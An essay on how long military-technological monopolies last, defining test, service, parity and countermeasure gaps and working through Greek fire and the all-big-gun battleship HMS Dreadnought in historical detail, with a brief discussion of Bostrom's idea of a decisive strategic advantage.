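# How Long Military-Technological Monopolies Last

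## What a military monopoly is and how to time its end

A military-technological monopoly is a period in which only one state or alliance can field a militarily important technology. The Byzantine Empire had one with Greek fire, a liquid incendiary that its warships sprayed at enemy fleets, and the United States had one with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Rivals usually respond by copying the weapon, buying it, stealing the design, reinventing it or finding ways to make it less effective. A government that has just acquired a weapon its rivals lack therefore has a practical reason to estimate how long its monopoly will last.

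In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched a "third offset strategy" to renew the American lead through robotics, big data, directed energy and similar technologies, at a cost of at least $18 billion in the first five years. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Mark Brow (2017), a US Air Force intelligence officer, asked how long an advantage bought this way would last. He compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft and concluded that it depends, an answer he called "wholly unsatisfying". The novelist John McKeon had asked the same question on a defence website in 2006 and answered that such advantages do not last long, but he based this on a single ship, HMS Dreadnought. Neither answer is much use to a planner, partly because people who discuss the matter mean different things by a monopoly, and very different things by its end.

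### Monopolies, leads and numbers

A state has a monopoly on a weapon when its rivals cannot field it at all, and a lead when they can but theirs is worse or came later. Superiority in numbers is different from both. By 1948 the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had 250 divisions facing fewer than 20 European and American ones, according to Battle (2026), *Atomic Cowboys*. This enormous advantage was not a monopoly, because every army involved knew how to raise a division.

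For some weapons, it is easy to tell a monopoly from a lead. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that a state either has the atomic bomb or lacks it, since there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city, whereas a country without stealth bombers can fly aircraft that are a bit less stealthy. Stealth can also be a yes-or-no matter, because an air-defence crew either can or cannot track an aircraft in time to shoot. But many weapons do come in degrees, and for those an analyst has to choose a threshold. Probably no state ever had a monopoly on stealth if any reduction in radar reflection counts, but one state may have had a monopoly for many years if the aircraft must be one that a modern air defence cannot reliably engage.

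Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the skill to use it, from its first holder to others. Imitation, the deliberate copying of a rival's weapon, is one form of diffusion. A countermeasure reduces what the weapon can do, and the state that develops it need not own the weapon. Gilli and Gilli (2019) explain in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that countermeasures only negate the holder's benefit, so a state that wants to project power over long distances or control the air still needs its own carriers or fighters. But in a review of Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Albert Chavez quotes Horowitz's finding that most countries would much rather counter the aircraft carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles than adopt carrier warfare. A state can therefore remain the only holder of a weapon after countermeasures have removed much of the weapon's value.

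### Four intervals

People who ask how long a monopoly lasted usually mean one of four intervals. An invented example shows how they differ. The country of Norland test-fires a homing torpedo in 1950, and its rival Sudria does the same in 1952. Norland's first torpedo squadron goes on patrol in 1953 and sinks a ship in a small war in 1954. Sudria cannot yet produce torpedoes in quantity, so its first squadron enters service only in 1958. In 1962, Sudria's ships begin to tow decoys that draw most of Norland's torpedoes away. In 1968, Sudria's torpedoes match Norland's in number and quality.

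| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Norland's torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test gap | Leader's first working demonstration | First rival's working demonstration | 1950–1952: 2 years |
| Service gap | Leader's first operational unit | First rival's operational unit | 1953–1958: 5 years |
| Parity gap | Leader's first operational unit | A rival has comparable numbers and quality | 1953–1968: 15 years |
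| Countermeasure gap | First operational use | A rival can largely neutralize the weapon without copying it | 1954–1962: 8 years |

Historians could report that Norland's advantage lasted 2, 5, 15 or 8 years, and all of them would be right.

The service gap comes closest to the definition of a monopoly, which depends on who can field the weapon. The test gap measures progress in science and engineering. It closes when a rival makes the weapon work once, even if the rival is still far from having a squadron with trained crews and spare parts. The parity gap includes both the monopoly and the years in which the rival catches up, so it measures a lead rather than a monopoly, and it requires a judgement about what "comparable" means. The countermeasure gap starts with first use because that is when rivals learn what they have to defeat. Brow makes a similar point using Horowitz's term "demonstration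 point": once a state has shown a weapon in action, every other state at least has proof that it is feasible.

The intervals can end in different orders. Sudria's decoys arrived before parity, and in other cases the countermeasure arrives before the rival has the weapon. A rival that tests the weapon second can even field it first, which makes the service gap negative.

Even with a definition, dating the end of a monopoly takes judgement. Brow considered March 1999 as the end of the American stealth advantage, because Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft that month. He rejected that date, partly because poor planning had sent F-117s along the same routes for days. He chose 2002, when a Washington think tank issued its first public papers on anti-access strategies, meaning layered defences of the kind that China and Russia were building to keep American forces at a distance.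 The publication date is a weak proxy for when those defences worked. It also applies only to the strongest rivals, since Brow holds that stealth continued to give the United States an advantage over weaker states. An estimate of a monopoly's length therefore means little unless the reader knows which rivals it covers.

### Base rates and what can spoil them

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, or how long it took to happen. An insurer quoting for a new driver starts from the accident record of similar drivers, then looks at the individual. A defence ministry assessing a new weapon could likewise start from how long earlier monopolies lasted, then adjust for factors such as the weapon's cost or the strength of the rival's industry.

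The alternative is to study one case in depth, as Ord (2022) does in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Ord warns readers to treat the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. One well-documented case can alert a planner to dangers that nobody had considered, but it cannot show what usually happens.

A set of cases is prone to selection bias, which arises when the way cases are chosen is related to the quantity being measured. Writers tend to choose famous weapons. Ord picked the bomb partly because historians have studied it thoroughly, and McKeon picked the most famous battleship of its age. Famous weapons have usually frightened rivals, who then work harder to match them, so their monopolies may be shorter than most. Fame can also bias the sample toward long monopolies, because people notice the ones that last.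 Brow says he included stealth "primarily due to its longevity as an advantage", which guaranteed at least one long case among his three, yet he describes the three as representative of technological innovation as a whole.

A list of monopolies leaves out military technologies that no state ever monopolized, such as radar, another of Brow's cases. The initial designs were German, and both Germany and Britain worked on radar before the war. Brow credits Britain's edge in 1940 to joining radar with its fighters and a system of command. A list of important new military technologies would include radar, with a monopoly of roughly zero years. A state that has only begun to develop a weapon needs to know both how likely the weapon is to bring a monopoly and how long that monopoly would last.

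Other monopolies had not ended when counting stopped, so only their minimum length is known. Statisticians call such cases censored. Suppose that three monopolies ended after 4, 6 and 9 years, and that two more are still running after 20 and 30. Leaving out the two unfinished cases gives an average of about 6 years. Treating them as if they ended today gives about 14, which is still too low because both will last longer. The median, the middle value when the lengths are put in order, is 9 years however long the two unfinished cases last. It is therefore a safer summary than the average, as long as the unfinished cases have already lasted longer than the median.

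The length of a monopoly also depends on what counts as the same technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) recounts that Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first wanted its aircraft to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare with it. Britain therefore led if the technology is a ship that carries aircraft, but followed if it is a fleet that fights mainly with carrier aircraft. Either definition is defensible, but switching between them from case to case distorts the comparison, since a broad definition tends to bring the first rival's date forward and a narrow one tends to push it back.

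### Decisive strategic advantage

Some of the interest in monopolies comes from a much stronger idea, the "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom's subject was artificial intelligence, but the definition is not specific to any technology, and he supported his argument with a table of past technology races in which the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds that the standard changes over time, since a technology that was sufficient in the year 1000 might not be today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy.

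A monopoly meets that standard only if its holder has enough units to matter against a large opponent, can find targets and reach them, and has leaders willing to use the units. The American atomic monopoly fell short on numbers and delivery. Battle recounts that the Strategic Air Command had only twenty-two aircraft able to carry the bomb in 1947, and *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that even a completely successful atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate.

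The intervals help measure how much time the holder has to use its monopoly. Norland was alone for five years, from 1953 to 1958. If it needed four years to arm the rest of its submarines, it had one year as the only holder with its whole fleet armed. The usable window is the shorter of the service gap and the wait for a countermeasure, minus the time the holder takes to build up, so even a long monopoly can leave none.

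Writers disagree about whether a decisive advantage requires the political will to use it. Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes will part of the definition, on the grounds that a weapon its holder would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts. By that definition, the same weapon can be decisive for one state but not for another. Bostrom's distinction is more useful for historical work because archives record stockpiles far better than they record what a leader would have done.

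Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, doubts that small groups often get so far. He writes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. A small group that is ahead still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is overwhelming. His argument applies less to a great power, which may do a large share of the world's research itself. Against this sort of scepticism, some readers of Grace's summary cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, saying that a few hundred men with superior weapons brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Other readers replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. If they are right, the case supports the view that a weapon rarely dominates on its own.

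### The seven cases

The cases that follow are Greek fire, the all-big-gun battleship, the jet engine, atomic and thermonuclear weapons, quiet submarines, stealth aircraft, and precision-guided weapons together with the networks that direct them. They were chosen for variety, and they run from the seventh century to the present and range in cost from a flamethrower on a wooden ship to a national nuclear programme. Their endings also differ. In one case spies helped the rival catch up sooner, and in another the rival bought machinery from firms in countries allied to the holder.

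The seven cases were chosen for variety, not at random. Six are from the twentieth century, and all seven are so well known that most military historians would think of them unprompted, so the biases described above apply in full. One long monopoly is still enough to refute the claim that monopolies never last, and a varied set is more likely to show the different ways they end. The cases are much less reliable for estimating frequencies. If five of the seven had ended within ten years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 29 to 96 percent, even if the seven had been drawn at random.

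## Greek fire and the Byzantine secret

Greek fire is the oldest of the seven cases and the most poorly documented. In the early 670s an Arab fleet threatened Constantinople, the Byzantine capital. The empire had lost Syria, Palestine and Egypt to Arab armies within a generation. The chronicler Theophanes writes that an architect named Kallinikos fled to the Byzantines from Heliopolis in Syria and made a "naval fire" that burned the Arab ships with their crews. The siege failed. A second Arab siege failed in 718, again after Byzantine ships had burned part of the attacking fleet.

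Emperors also used the weapon against their own subjects, and it helped the central fleet defeat naval rebels in 727 and again in the 820s. In 941 a small Byzantine squadron met a much larger fleet of the Rus, raiders from the region of Kiev. Many of the Rus jumped overboard and drowned rather than burn. They still remembered this thirty years later, when the sight of Byzantine fire ships coming up the Danube frightened their garrison at Dorostolon, as Kokoszko and Leszka (2012), in *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire*, recount from another chronicler, Leo the Deacon.

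Theophanes wrote in the early ninth century, about 140 years after the first siege, and his dates are not quite consistent. Suszczenia (2023) points out in *Alternatywna broń ogniowa epoki bizantyńskiej* that Theophanes has the emperor stationing ships with fire-throwing tubes south of the city in 671–672, a year before Kallinikos supposedly invented the weapon. Theophanes may have overlooked his own earlier entry. The historian James Partington thought instead that craftsmen in Constantinople had invented the weapon and that Kallinikos improved it. The early 670s are a reasonable starting date under either explanation, but the inventor's identity is less certain.

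### A weapon of several parts

Fire was already an old weapon by the 670s. Greek armies were using pitch and sulphur in the fifth century BC, and defenders of the fortress of Petra threw pots of naphtha, a form of petroleum, at Byzantine siege engines in 550–551. The new development was a ship that could spray a burning liquid at another ship.

Byzantine writers never recorded the full composition of the liquid. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, reports wide agreement that it was based on petroleum and had nothing to do with gunpowder. Part of the evidence is linguistic. Byzantines sometimes called the weapon "Median fire", and the sixth-century historian Procopius mentions "Median oil" as a name for naphtha. The empire could get crude oil from natural seeps near the Black Sea.

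The fuel was only one component of the weapon. In the usual reconstruction, a pump put the liquid under pressure, a brazier may have warmed it first, and a crewman aimed the jet through a swivelling, bronze-covered nozzle with a flame at its mouth. The Greek word *siphon* can mean the pump or only the tube, which is one reason scholars still argue about the design. Iron shields protected the operators, who had their own job title. The apparatus usually sat in the bow of a dromon, a fast oared warship, whose crew had to bring it very close to the enemy.

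John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, helped build a working version in 2002 that threw a flame about 15 metres. Suszczenia reports that when the team heated the mixture, it leaked through the porous metal and gave off dangerous fumes, and the tank might have exploded. The team left out the heating in the final version. Only two texts, a Latin manuscript and a Norse saga, clearly describe a furnace, and neither is Byzantine. Suszczenia therefore suspects that the sources mix up two machines, one with a pump and a simpler one with bellows and a cauldron, of a type that Greek soldiers had used at the siege of Delium in 424 BC. Another scholar, Theodoros Korres, argues that the weapon was a pot of burning fuel thrown by a catapult. The 2002 trial shows that craftsmen with medieval materials could have built a pump-driven flamethrower, but not that the Byzantines built theirs the same way.

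### How the secret held

The best-known account of Byzantine secrecy is by the historian Alex Roland. In *Secrecy, technology, and war* (1992), he treats Greek fire as a system of fuel, apparatus, ships and crews. He argues that technicians and operators each knew only their own component, so that no prisoner or deserter could give away the whole. In *War and Technology* (2009), Roland calls Greek fire "the only truly secret weapon of the ancient and medieval world".

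The Byzantines also had a rule against sharing Greek fire. In the tenth century Emperor Constantine VII wrote a manual of statecraft for his son Romanos, which told him how to answer foreigners who asked for the fire. He was to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great, the first Christian emperor, and had ordered that only Christians should make it, and only in the imperial city. *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* (Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides, 2026) quotes a translation of the order: "nor should it be sent nor taught to any other nation whatsoever". The story is worthless as history, because Constantine the Great died in 337, more than three centuries before Kallinikos. But Constantine VII added that an official had once taken a bribe to hand over the fire, and that flames from heaven consumed him as he entered a church. The emperor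 had less reason to invent the leak than the punishment, which could discourage other leaks.

The Byzantines can hardly have hidden the apparatus itself. Suszczenia cites a tenth-century inventory for an expedition to Crete in which 68 ships had 164 siphons, so hundreds of sailors must have worked beside them. Any secrecy would have depended on how few people understood the fuel and knew how to prepare it.

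Dividing the knowledge among workshops makes the secret harder to steal but easier to lose, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose four workshops each hold one essential part, and in any generation an enemy has a 5 percent chance of learning each part. If the chances are independent, the enemy has about a 6 in a million chance of learning all four in a given generation. But if each workshop also has a 5 percent chance of dying out without successors, the state has about a 19 percent chance per generation of losing at least one part, and with it the weapon. Real leaks are not independent, since an enemy who captures a ship may get the siphon, the fuel and the crew together.

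### What the captures gave away

This happened, at least in part, in November 812. The Bulgar ruler Krum took the Black Sea port of Mesembria, and Theophanes reports that his men found 36 brass siphons and a considerable quantity of the liquid. Theophanes was alive at the time, so his evidence is much better here than for the 670s. (Some modern accounts date the capture to 814.)

The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov concluded that the Bulgars had thereby learned the secret. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, for four reasons:

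- The siphons were bulky equipment made for warships, and the Bulgars had no navy.
- No source mentions the Bulgars using the weapon until their defence of the fortress of Moria, between 174 and 203 years later, and even there the account may refer to ordinary incendiaries.
- An operator needed to know how to manage temperature and pressure, and modern researchers have found this hard to work out.
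- Someone who examined the liquid might have recognised its main ingredients but not their proportions, and there is no sign that anyone who knew how to make it was in Mesembria.

The last two reasons describe a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The first reason is the strongest, but it also makes Mesembria a weak test of Byzantine secrecy, because a state without warships had little incentive to copy a naval weapon even if it knew how. The Bulgars may still have used what they captured. The *Preface* to the journal issue that carried Kokoszko and Leszka's article says that Bulgarians and Cumans, a steppe people, apparently used Greek fire without producing it.

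Arab states had fleets, and they had a chance to acquire Greek fire in 827. Euphemios, the Byzantine commander in western Sicily, rebelled and allied himself with the Aghlabid ruler of Ifriqiya, roughly modern Tunisia (Jäckh, *827*, 2019). Arab forces captured at least one fire ship intact that year. Some historians suspect that Euphemios also told his new allies how the weapon worked and that they could use it by the 830s. Kokoszko and Leszka reply that the Arabs would still have been far worse at using it than the Byzantines, but they offer no evidence.

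Arab armies had petroleum weapons of their own. The Abbasid caliphs kept special troops in protective suits who threw copper vessels of burning oil. In 904 a Muslim fleet attacked Thessaloniki, and Kaminiates, a resident whom the attackers captured, described the siege. The besiegers lashed their ships together in pairs and built fighting platforms high above the decks, from which some of them threw earthenware pots of prepared fire at the defenders on the walls. Byzantine crews threw similar pots, so the two sides shared part of the technology.

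The main dispute is whether Arab ships also carried siphons. Many historians think they never did, but Christides, in *Ближний Восток и его соседи* ("The Middle East and its neighbours"), writes that a siphon for Greek fire was the main weapon of warships in Muslim Spain and that the fleet there had a special vessel, the *harraqah*, for carrying liquid fire. He also complains that modern scholars underestimate Arab use of the weapon, and he cites Roland's study as typical. The Latin manuscript on which scholars rely for the furnace and the bronze tube supports him, because it attributes them to "Saracens", meaning Muslims, and not to Byzantines. Its author may have been confused, since he was describing a foreign weapon from far away, but historians who accept his account of the machine need a reason for rejecting what he wrote about its owners.

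No surviving source proves that an Arab state reproduced the whole system of fuel, pump, ships and trained crews. This lack of evidence does not prove that none did, especially because most studies start from Byzantine texts.

### Range, weather and vinegar

A weapon that reached 15 metres was useful only at close quarters, well within bowshot. Crews could use it safely only in a calm sea and with a favourable wind. The naval historian John Pryor denies that it was a "ship-killer" like the ram in antiquity.

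Muslim captains adapted by keeping their distance and covering the vulnerable parts of their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar. When Byzantine ships threw fire at the Bulgarian fortress of Vidin in 1002–1003, the defenders put it out. Cartwright, in *Greek Fire*, judges that such defences had little success, and the weapon continued to destroy fleets that came close, including another Rus fleet in 1043. A captain who stayed out of range saved his ships but gave up the chance to board or force a blockade, which was often enough for a Byzantine admiral defending Constantinople.

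### How the weapon disappeared

The historian Anna Komnene, an emperor's daughter, describes a battle against a Pisan fleet near Rhodes in 1099, in which Greek fire came out of gilded lions' heads on the bows of the Byzantine ships. She complains that the crews wasted some of it, which suggests that it was expensive. This is one of the last detailed accounts of the weapon at sea. In 1108 Byzantine soldiers used fire against the Normans on land, but Anna describes them blowing it through reeds, a much simpler device. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides put the weapon's naval use as late as the 1180s. When the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203, the defenders improvised fire ships, but no one reports Greek fire, even though the enemy fleet lay just off the city.

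The Byzantines lost Greek fire without a rival taking it from them. Historians offer three compatible explanations: the empire had run down its navy over the previous twenty years, it had lost access to the regions that supplied the oil, and the few people who knew the secret may have died without passing it on. The naval decline has the strongest support, because it is well attested and would have removed the ships, crews and practice all at once. Oil shortages could also have stopped production, though they would not by themselves have erased the knowledge. The evidence for the third explanation is mostly that nobody knew the formula afterwards. It fits Roland's account well, since a secret divided among a few specialists is easy to lose once the state stops paying them.

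### Seven centuries or five

Cartwright writes that the Byzantines alone held the formula for "over seven centuries". Counting from 678, his date for the first use, the monopoly would have lasted past 1378. Yet he also writes that the use of Greek fire is unrecorded from the Fourth Crusade onwards, which leaves about 525 years. The larger figure works only if the secret survived until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides do say that the recipe died with the empire that year, but their dates for its use span about 510 years. Even if it survived until then, a recipe unused for two and a half centuries did not give the empire a weapon it could field.

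The name "Greek fire" has added to the confusion. It was the crusaders' term, and Western writers applied it to almost any incendiary, including those that Muslim armies hurled at crusaders in the thirteenth century. The Byzantines never had a monopoly on petroleum as a weapon, so the intervals below apply to the ship-mounted siphon. They start in about 672 and end in 1099, the year of the last well-described battle, because later dates are doubtful.

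| Interval | Greek fire |
|---|---|
| Test gap | At least 430 years, with no proven demonstration by a rival; about 160 if Arab forces had working siphons by the 830s |
| Service gap | At least 430 years, and about 530 if the weapon remained in service until 1204; about 160 if Arab fleets fielded it in the 830s |
| Parity gap | At least 430 years; no rival is known to have matched the Byzantines in numbers and quality |
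| Countermeasure gap | Unknown; Muslim navies found partial defences at some undated point, but the weapon still defeated a Rus fleet after 370 years |

The first three figures are censored, because the holder's own use ended before any rival is proven to have had the weapon. They also cover only the empire's neighbours. Chinese soldiers were using a pump-driven naphtha flamethrower by 919, about 250 years after Kallinikos, so a worldwide test gap would be much shorter, though China was too far away for this to matter to the Byzantine navy.

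## HMS Dreadnought and the all-big-gun battleship

The British navy commissioned the battleship HMS Dreadnought on 2 December 1906, and no other country had a ship of her type in service until 1 October 1909, so Britain's monopoly lasted about two years and ten months. The ship became so famous that all battleships of her type came to be called "dreadnoughts", and earlier battleships "pre-dreadnoughts".

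### What was new in 1906

A typical battleship of 1905 had four 12-inch guns and an assortment of smaller ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, and its only other guns were light ones to drive off torpedo boats. Eight of the 12-inch guns could fire to the same side, twice as many as on older ships.

Navies adopted a single size of heavy gun so that their ships could fight at longer range. Around 1900, gunnery reformers in Britain and the United States were raising the expected distance of a sea battle to about 6,000 yards. At that distance, a gunner corrected his aim by watching where his shells splashed. If shells of several sizes landed together, he could not tell which splash came from which gun. Navies also expected the range of torpedoes to increase soon, which gave them another reason to fight from far away, where medium guns did little damage.

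Dreadnought was also the first battleship to use steam turbines instead of piston engines. The turbines raised the usual speed from 18 knots to 21 and saved 1,000 tons, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing. Piston engines risked breaking down if they ran at full speed for long (Abbatiello, 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*), while the turbines could sustain almost 21 knots.

In 1903 the US Naval War College tested the all-big-gun design in war games and concluded that a ship with twelve 11- or 12-inch guns was worth three of the battleships then in service. Gilli and Gilli similarly credit Dreadnought with the firepower of two to three older battleships. The navy with the most old ships loses the most when a new ship can match several of them. Echevarria (2015) writes in *Strategy and Arms Races* that Dreadnought made obsolete some 50 British capital ships, the largest class of warship.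 "Obsolete" is a little strong, because Britain still had 40 of its older battleships in 1914, but none of them could outfight or outrun a dreadnought.

### An idea that several navies had

Naval thinkers in Italy, the United States and Britain developed the idea of an all-big-gun battleship at about the same time. The Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti proposed one for the British navy in the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships* in 1903, after his own navy had declined to build one. An American officer, Homer Poundstone, had argued for a similar ship a few months earlier. Admiral John Fisher was working on such designs by the time he became the professional head of the British navy in October 1904.

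| Ship | Keel laid | Launched | Commissioned | Keel to commissioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satsuma (Japan) | May 1905 | November 1906 | March 1910 | 58 months |
| Dreadnought (Britain) | October 1905 | February 1906 | December 1906 | 14 months |
| Michigan (United States) | December 1906 | May 1908 | January 1910 | 37 months |
| South Carolina (United States) | December 1906 | July 1908 | March 1910 | 38 months |
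| Superb (Britain) | February 1907 | November 1907 | May 1909 | 28 months |
| Nassau (Germany) | July 1907 | March 1908 | October 1909 | 26 months |

Japan began its all-big-gun battleship, Satsuma, before Britain began Dreadnought. The plan called for twelve 12-inch guns, but these were so scarce that she received only four, plus twelve 10-inch guns, and naval historians class her as a "semi-dreadnought". Most of Japan's warships in 1905 had come from British yards, as Gilli and Gilli note, and Japanese industry could not yet supply what the country's designers wanted.

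The US Congress authorized the battleships South Carolina and Michigan in March 1905, seven months before British workers laid Dreadnought's keel. The navy's design bureau had resisted the all-big-gun design for more than a year, insisting that light guns would decide a battle, and the navy did not order the ships until 1906. Congress had limited them to 16,000 tons, so they kept piston engines and made only about 18.5 knots. But their gun layout was better than Dreadnought's. All the turrets stood on the centreline, one pair at each end, with the inner turret of each pair firing over the outer one. The ships could therefore fire all eight of their guns to either side, which gave them the same broadside as Dreadnought with its ten guns.

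Germany's case is harder to classify because it was partly parallel invention and partly imitation. Its designers had been working on a new battleship since 1903, and Kaiser Wilhelm II approved a version with eight 11-inch guns in March 1905. Gilli and Gilli describe a slower start, in which German yards knew of the all-big-gun concept from 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. In both accounts, German designers knew of the idea before Dreadnought was launched.

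For at least the first 24 months of its 34-month monopoly, Britain had only one dreadnought battleship. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, regarded Dreadnought as an experiment and delayed further orders until the ship had completed its trials. It ordered Superb on 26 December 1906, and Superb and its two sister ships entered service only in 1909. From 1908 Britain also had the first of its battlecruisers, which carried the same guns but had less armour so that they could be faster.

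### Why Germany could follow quickly

Most of Dreadnought's parts already existed. Charles Parsons had invented his steam turbine in 1884 and demonstrated it in 1897 by racing his yacht past the assembled fleet at up to 34 knots. To save time, the builders used guns and turrets already completed for other ships. For this reason, the political scientist Robert Farley objects to comparing dreadnoughts with stealth aircraft. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, the Gillis reply that some of the parts were barely ready. Turbines did not reach warships until the late 1890s, and the Royal Navy did not choose its standard fire-control system, which calculated where to aim, until 1913.

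Germany also had the industry to make the parts. It built the four Nassau-class ships in four different yards. Krupp's 6-inch armour plate stopped shells about as well as a British competitor's 8-inch plate, and the German chemical industry made excellent propellants. Gilli and Gilli emphasize that the country had little else to draw on. It bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 it had been building battleships for only slightly more than ten years. They estimate that Germany nevertheless managed in "three to five years" to copy a ship that drew on five decades of British know-how.

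Germany's naval leaders could have moved faster. The Kaiser repeatedly interfered with the designs. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval office, feared that more expensive ships would break up the parliamentary coalition that voted for his fleet, and he held back research on turbines and long-range guns. The speed with which German industry copied the ship is more impressive given these obstacles.

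Nassau was slower and less heavily armed than Dreadnought, though. She had piston engines, a design speed of 19 knots and twelve 11-inch guns, only eight of which could fire to one side because four of her six turrets stood along the sides of the ship. Her broadside weighed about a fifth less than Dreadnought's. Part of the difference was deliberate. The chief designer, Hans Bürkner, preferred protection to armament and made the belt armour as thick as the calibre of the heavy guns, according to Herwig, in *New Course*.

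### What took longer

Germany's first turbine-driven battleships, the Kaiser class, began to enter service in 1912, more than five years after Dreadnought. The main obstacle was money. Parsons wanted a royalty of one million marks per engine, and in 1905 the navy's construction department advised against turbines in heavy ships. Tirpitz later persuaded a British company to open a turbine plant in Germany but did little to share its knowledge with German firms. Gilli and Gilli report that firms without foreign partners were nonetheless making modern turbines by 1910–11, while the military history blog Weapons and Warfare writes that only one German firm could make large ones. The US Navy had a turbine-driven dreadnought, North Dakota, in April 1910, so a rival willing to pay could close this gap in a little over three years.

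Bigger ships also needed bigger docks and a wider Kiel Canal, which linked the Baltic and the North Sea. The German parliament approved the money in 1906, and the work lasted until June 1914. Until then, Germany's dreadnoughts could still fight, but they had to take the longer route around Denmark to move between the two seas.

The German navy was slow to improve its fire control because it did not expect to need better equipment. Until 1910 it designed its equipment for battles at around 6,000 yards. After Dreadnought appeared, it began work on a better rangefinder, bought a British one for comparison and found that the two performed about equally. According to Gilli and Gilli, by 1915 German rangefinders were as accurate at 20,000 yards as the standard British ones were at 15,000–16,000.

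The Gillis' best evidence on overall quality comes from the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the only full meeting of the British and German fleets. British ships scored 117 hits, or 2.45 percent of their shots, and German ships 83, or 2.3 percent. A difference that small could easily be chance. Hit rates depend on light, distance and training as well as equipment. German fire began excellently and worsened, while British fire improved, which the Gillis attribute to British drill and experience. Jutland is therefore good evidence that neither side had a decisive technical advantage in gunnery by 1916, but it cannot show when Germany caught up.

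### Losing the monopoly, keeping the lead

Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, lists the ships by the yearly programme that funded them, and Abbatiello gives the wartime totals. Both include battlecruisers.

| Dreadnoughts | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by the end of the 1905 programme | 4 | 0 |
| Funded by the end of the 1906 programme | 7 | 2 |
| Funded by the end of the 1907 programme | 10 | 5 |
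| In service, August 1914 | 29 | 17 |
| Present at Jutland, May 1916 | 37 | 21 |

Germany had four dreadnought battleships in service by the end of 1910 and thirteen by the end of 1913. Britain responded by building more. After a public panic with the slogan "We Want Eight", it ordered six battleships and two battlecruisers in 1909. It also kept improving the type, and by 1912 was designing ships with 15-inch guns.

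Tirpitz hoped that two German capital ships for every three British ones would make Britain share power. In 1914 Germany had 59 percent as many dreadnoughts as Britain, a little over two ships short of his target. Echevarria considers the race over by mid-1913, when Germany was already shifting money to its army. The foreword to Skold (2023), *The Race with No Finish Line*, also regards Britain as the winner, but notes that war broke out anyway.

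### The older fleet that Britain devalued

Contemporaries and later historians have accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's huge lead in pre-dreadnoughts. Dreadnought made those ships second-rate, which let Germany start again on nearly equal terms. The war college rated one dreadnought as equal to three older battleships, so by that measure Germany's four Nassau-class ships alone were worth twelve.

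According to Echevarria's figures, Britain had 40 pre-dreadnoughts to Germany's 21, a ratio of 1.9 to 1, and its lead in dreadnoughts was 1.7 to 1. It lost more of its advantage in large cruisers, where it had led by 34 to 9 before battlecruisers outclassed those ships. On this rough comparison, Fisher's critics are right that Britain's lead shrank, though not by much in battleships. The greater harm was financial, since Britain had to buy a second fleet to stay ahead.

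Fisher's defenders reply that rivals were about to build such ships anyway. Abbatiello writes that the Admiralty had learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans and wanted to build one first. The laying of Satsuma's keel, the vote in Congress and the German design of March 1905 support their argument. Britain could not have preserved the value of its old fleet for more than a few years by waiting.

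Britain could have waited for the Americans to start and still have finished ahead of them. Superb was laid down seven weeks after Michigan but entered service seven months earlier. Britain had no such margin against Germany. Dreadnought's 14-month construction was exceptional, and Nassau took slightly less time to build than Superb. If Britain had waited for Germany, the Admiralty would also have had to learn of a German ship almost as soon as work on her began. Going first was a reasonable precaution, and Herwig judges that Fisher's new ships, together with his other reforms, "effectively blunted" the German challenge.

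### Torpedoes, mines and submarines

A weaker navy could still endanger the British fleet, because a torpedo or a mine could sink a battleship at a small fraction of her price. Dreadnought's designers added internal bulkheads to protect her ammunition from underwater explosions after a Russian battleship survived a Japanese torpedo. In October 1914 a German mine sank HMS Audacious, a dreadnought about a year old.

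Germany's navy had the most to gain from submarines but had neglected them. By Echevarria's count, it had only 22 in 1914, most of them obsolete, while Britain had 88 and France 76. Submarines and mines made British admirals more cautious about where they took their ships, but the British fleet still controlled the exits from the North Sea when the war ended. Dreadnought herself never fought another battleship. Her one notable success was ramming and sinking a German submarine in March 1915.

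In the intervals below, the defining feature is a uniform battery of heavy guns. If turbines are also required, the service gap rises to about three years and four months and ends with North Dakota instead of Nassau.

| Interval | All-big-gun battleship |
|---|---|
| Test gap | At most 3 years, from Dreadnought's sea trials in October 1906 to Nassau's commissioning in October 1909 |
| Service gap | 2 years and 10 months, from December 1906 to October 1909 |
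| Parity gap | At least 12 years against Germany, which roughly matched British quality by 1916 but had not matched British numbers when the war ended in 1918 |
| Countermeasure gap | At least 4 years from the outbreak of war in 1914; mines and torpedoes restricted the British fleet but did not neutralize it |

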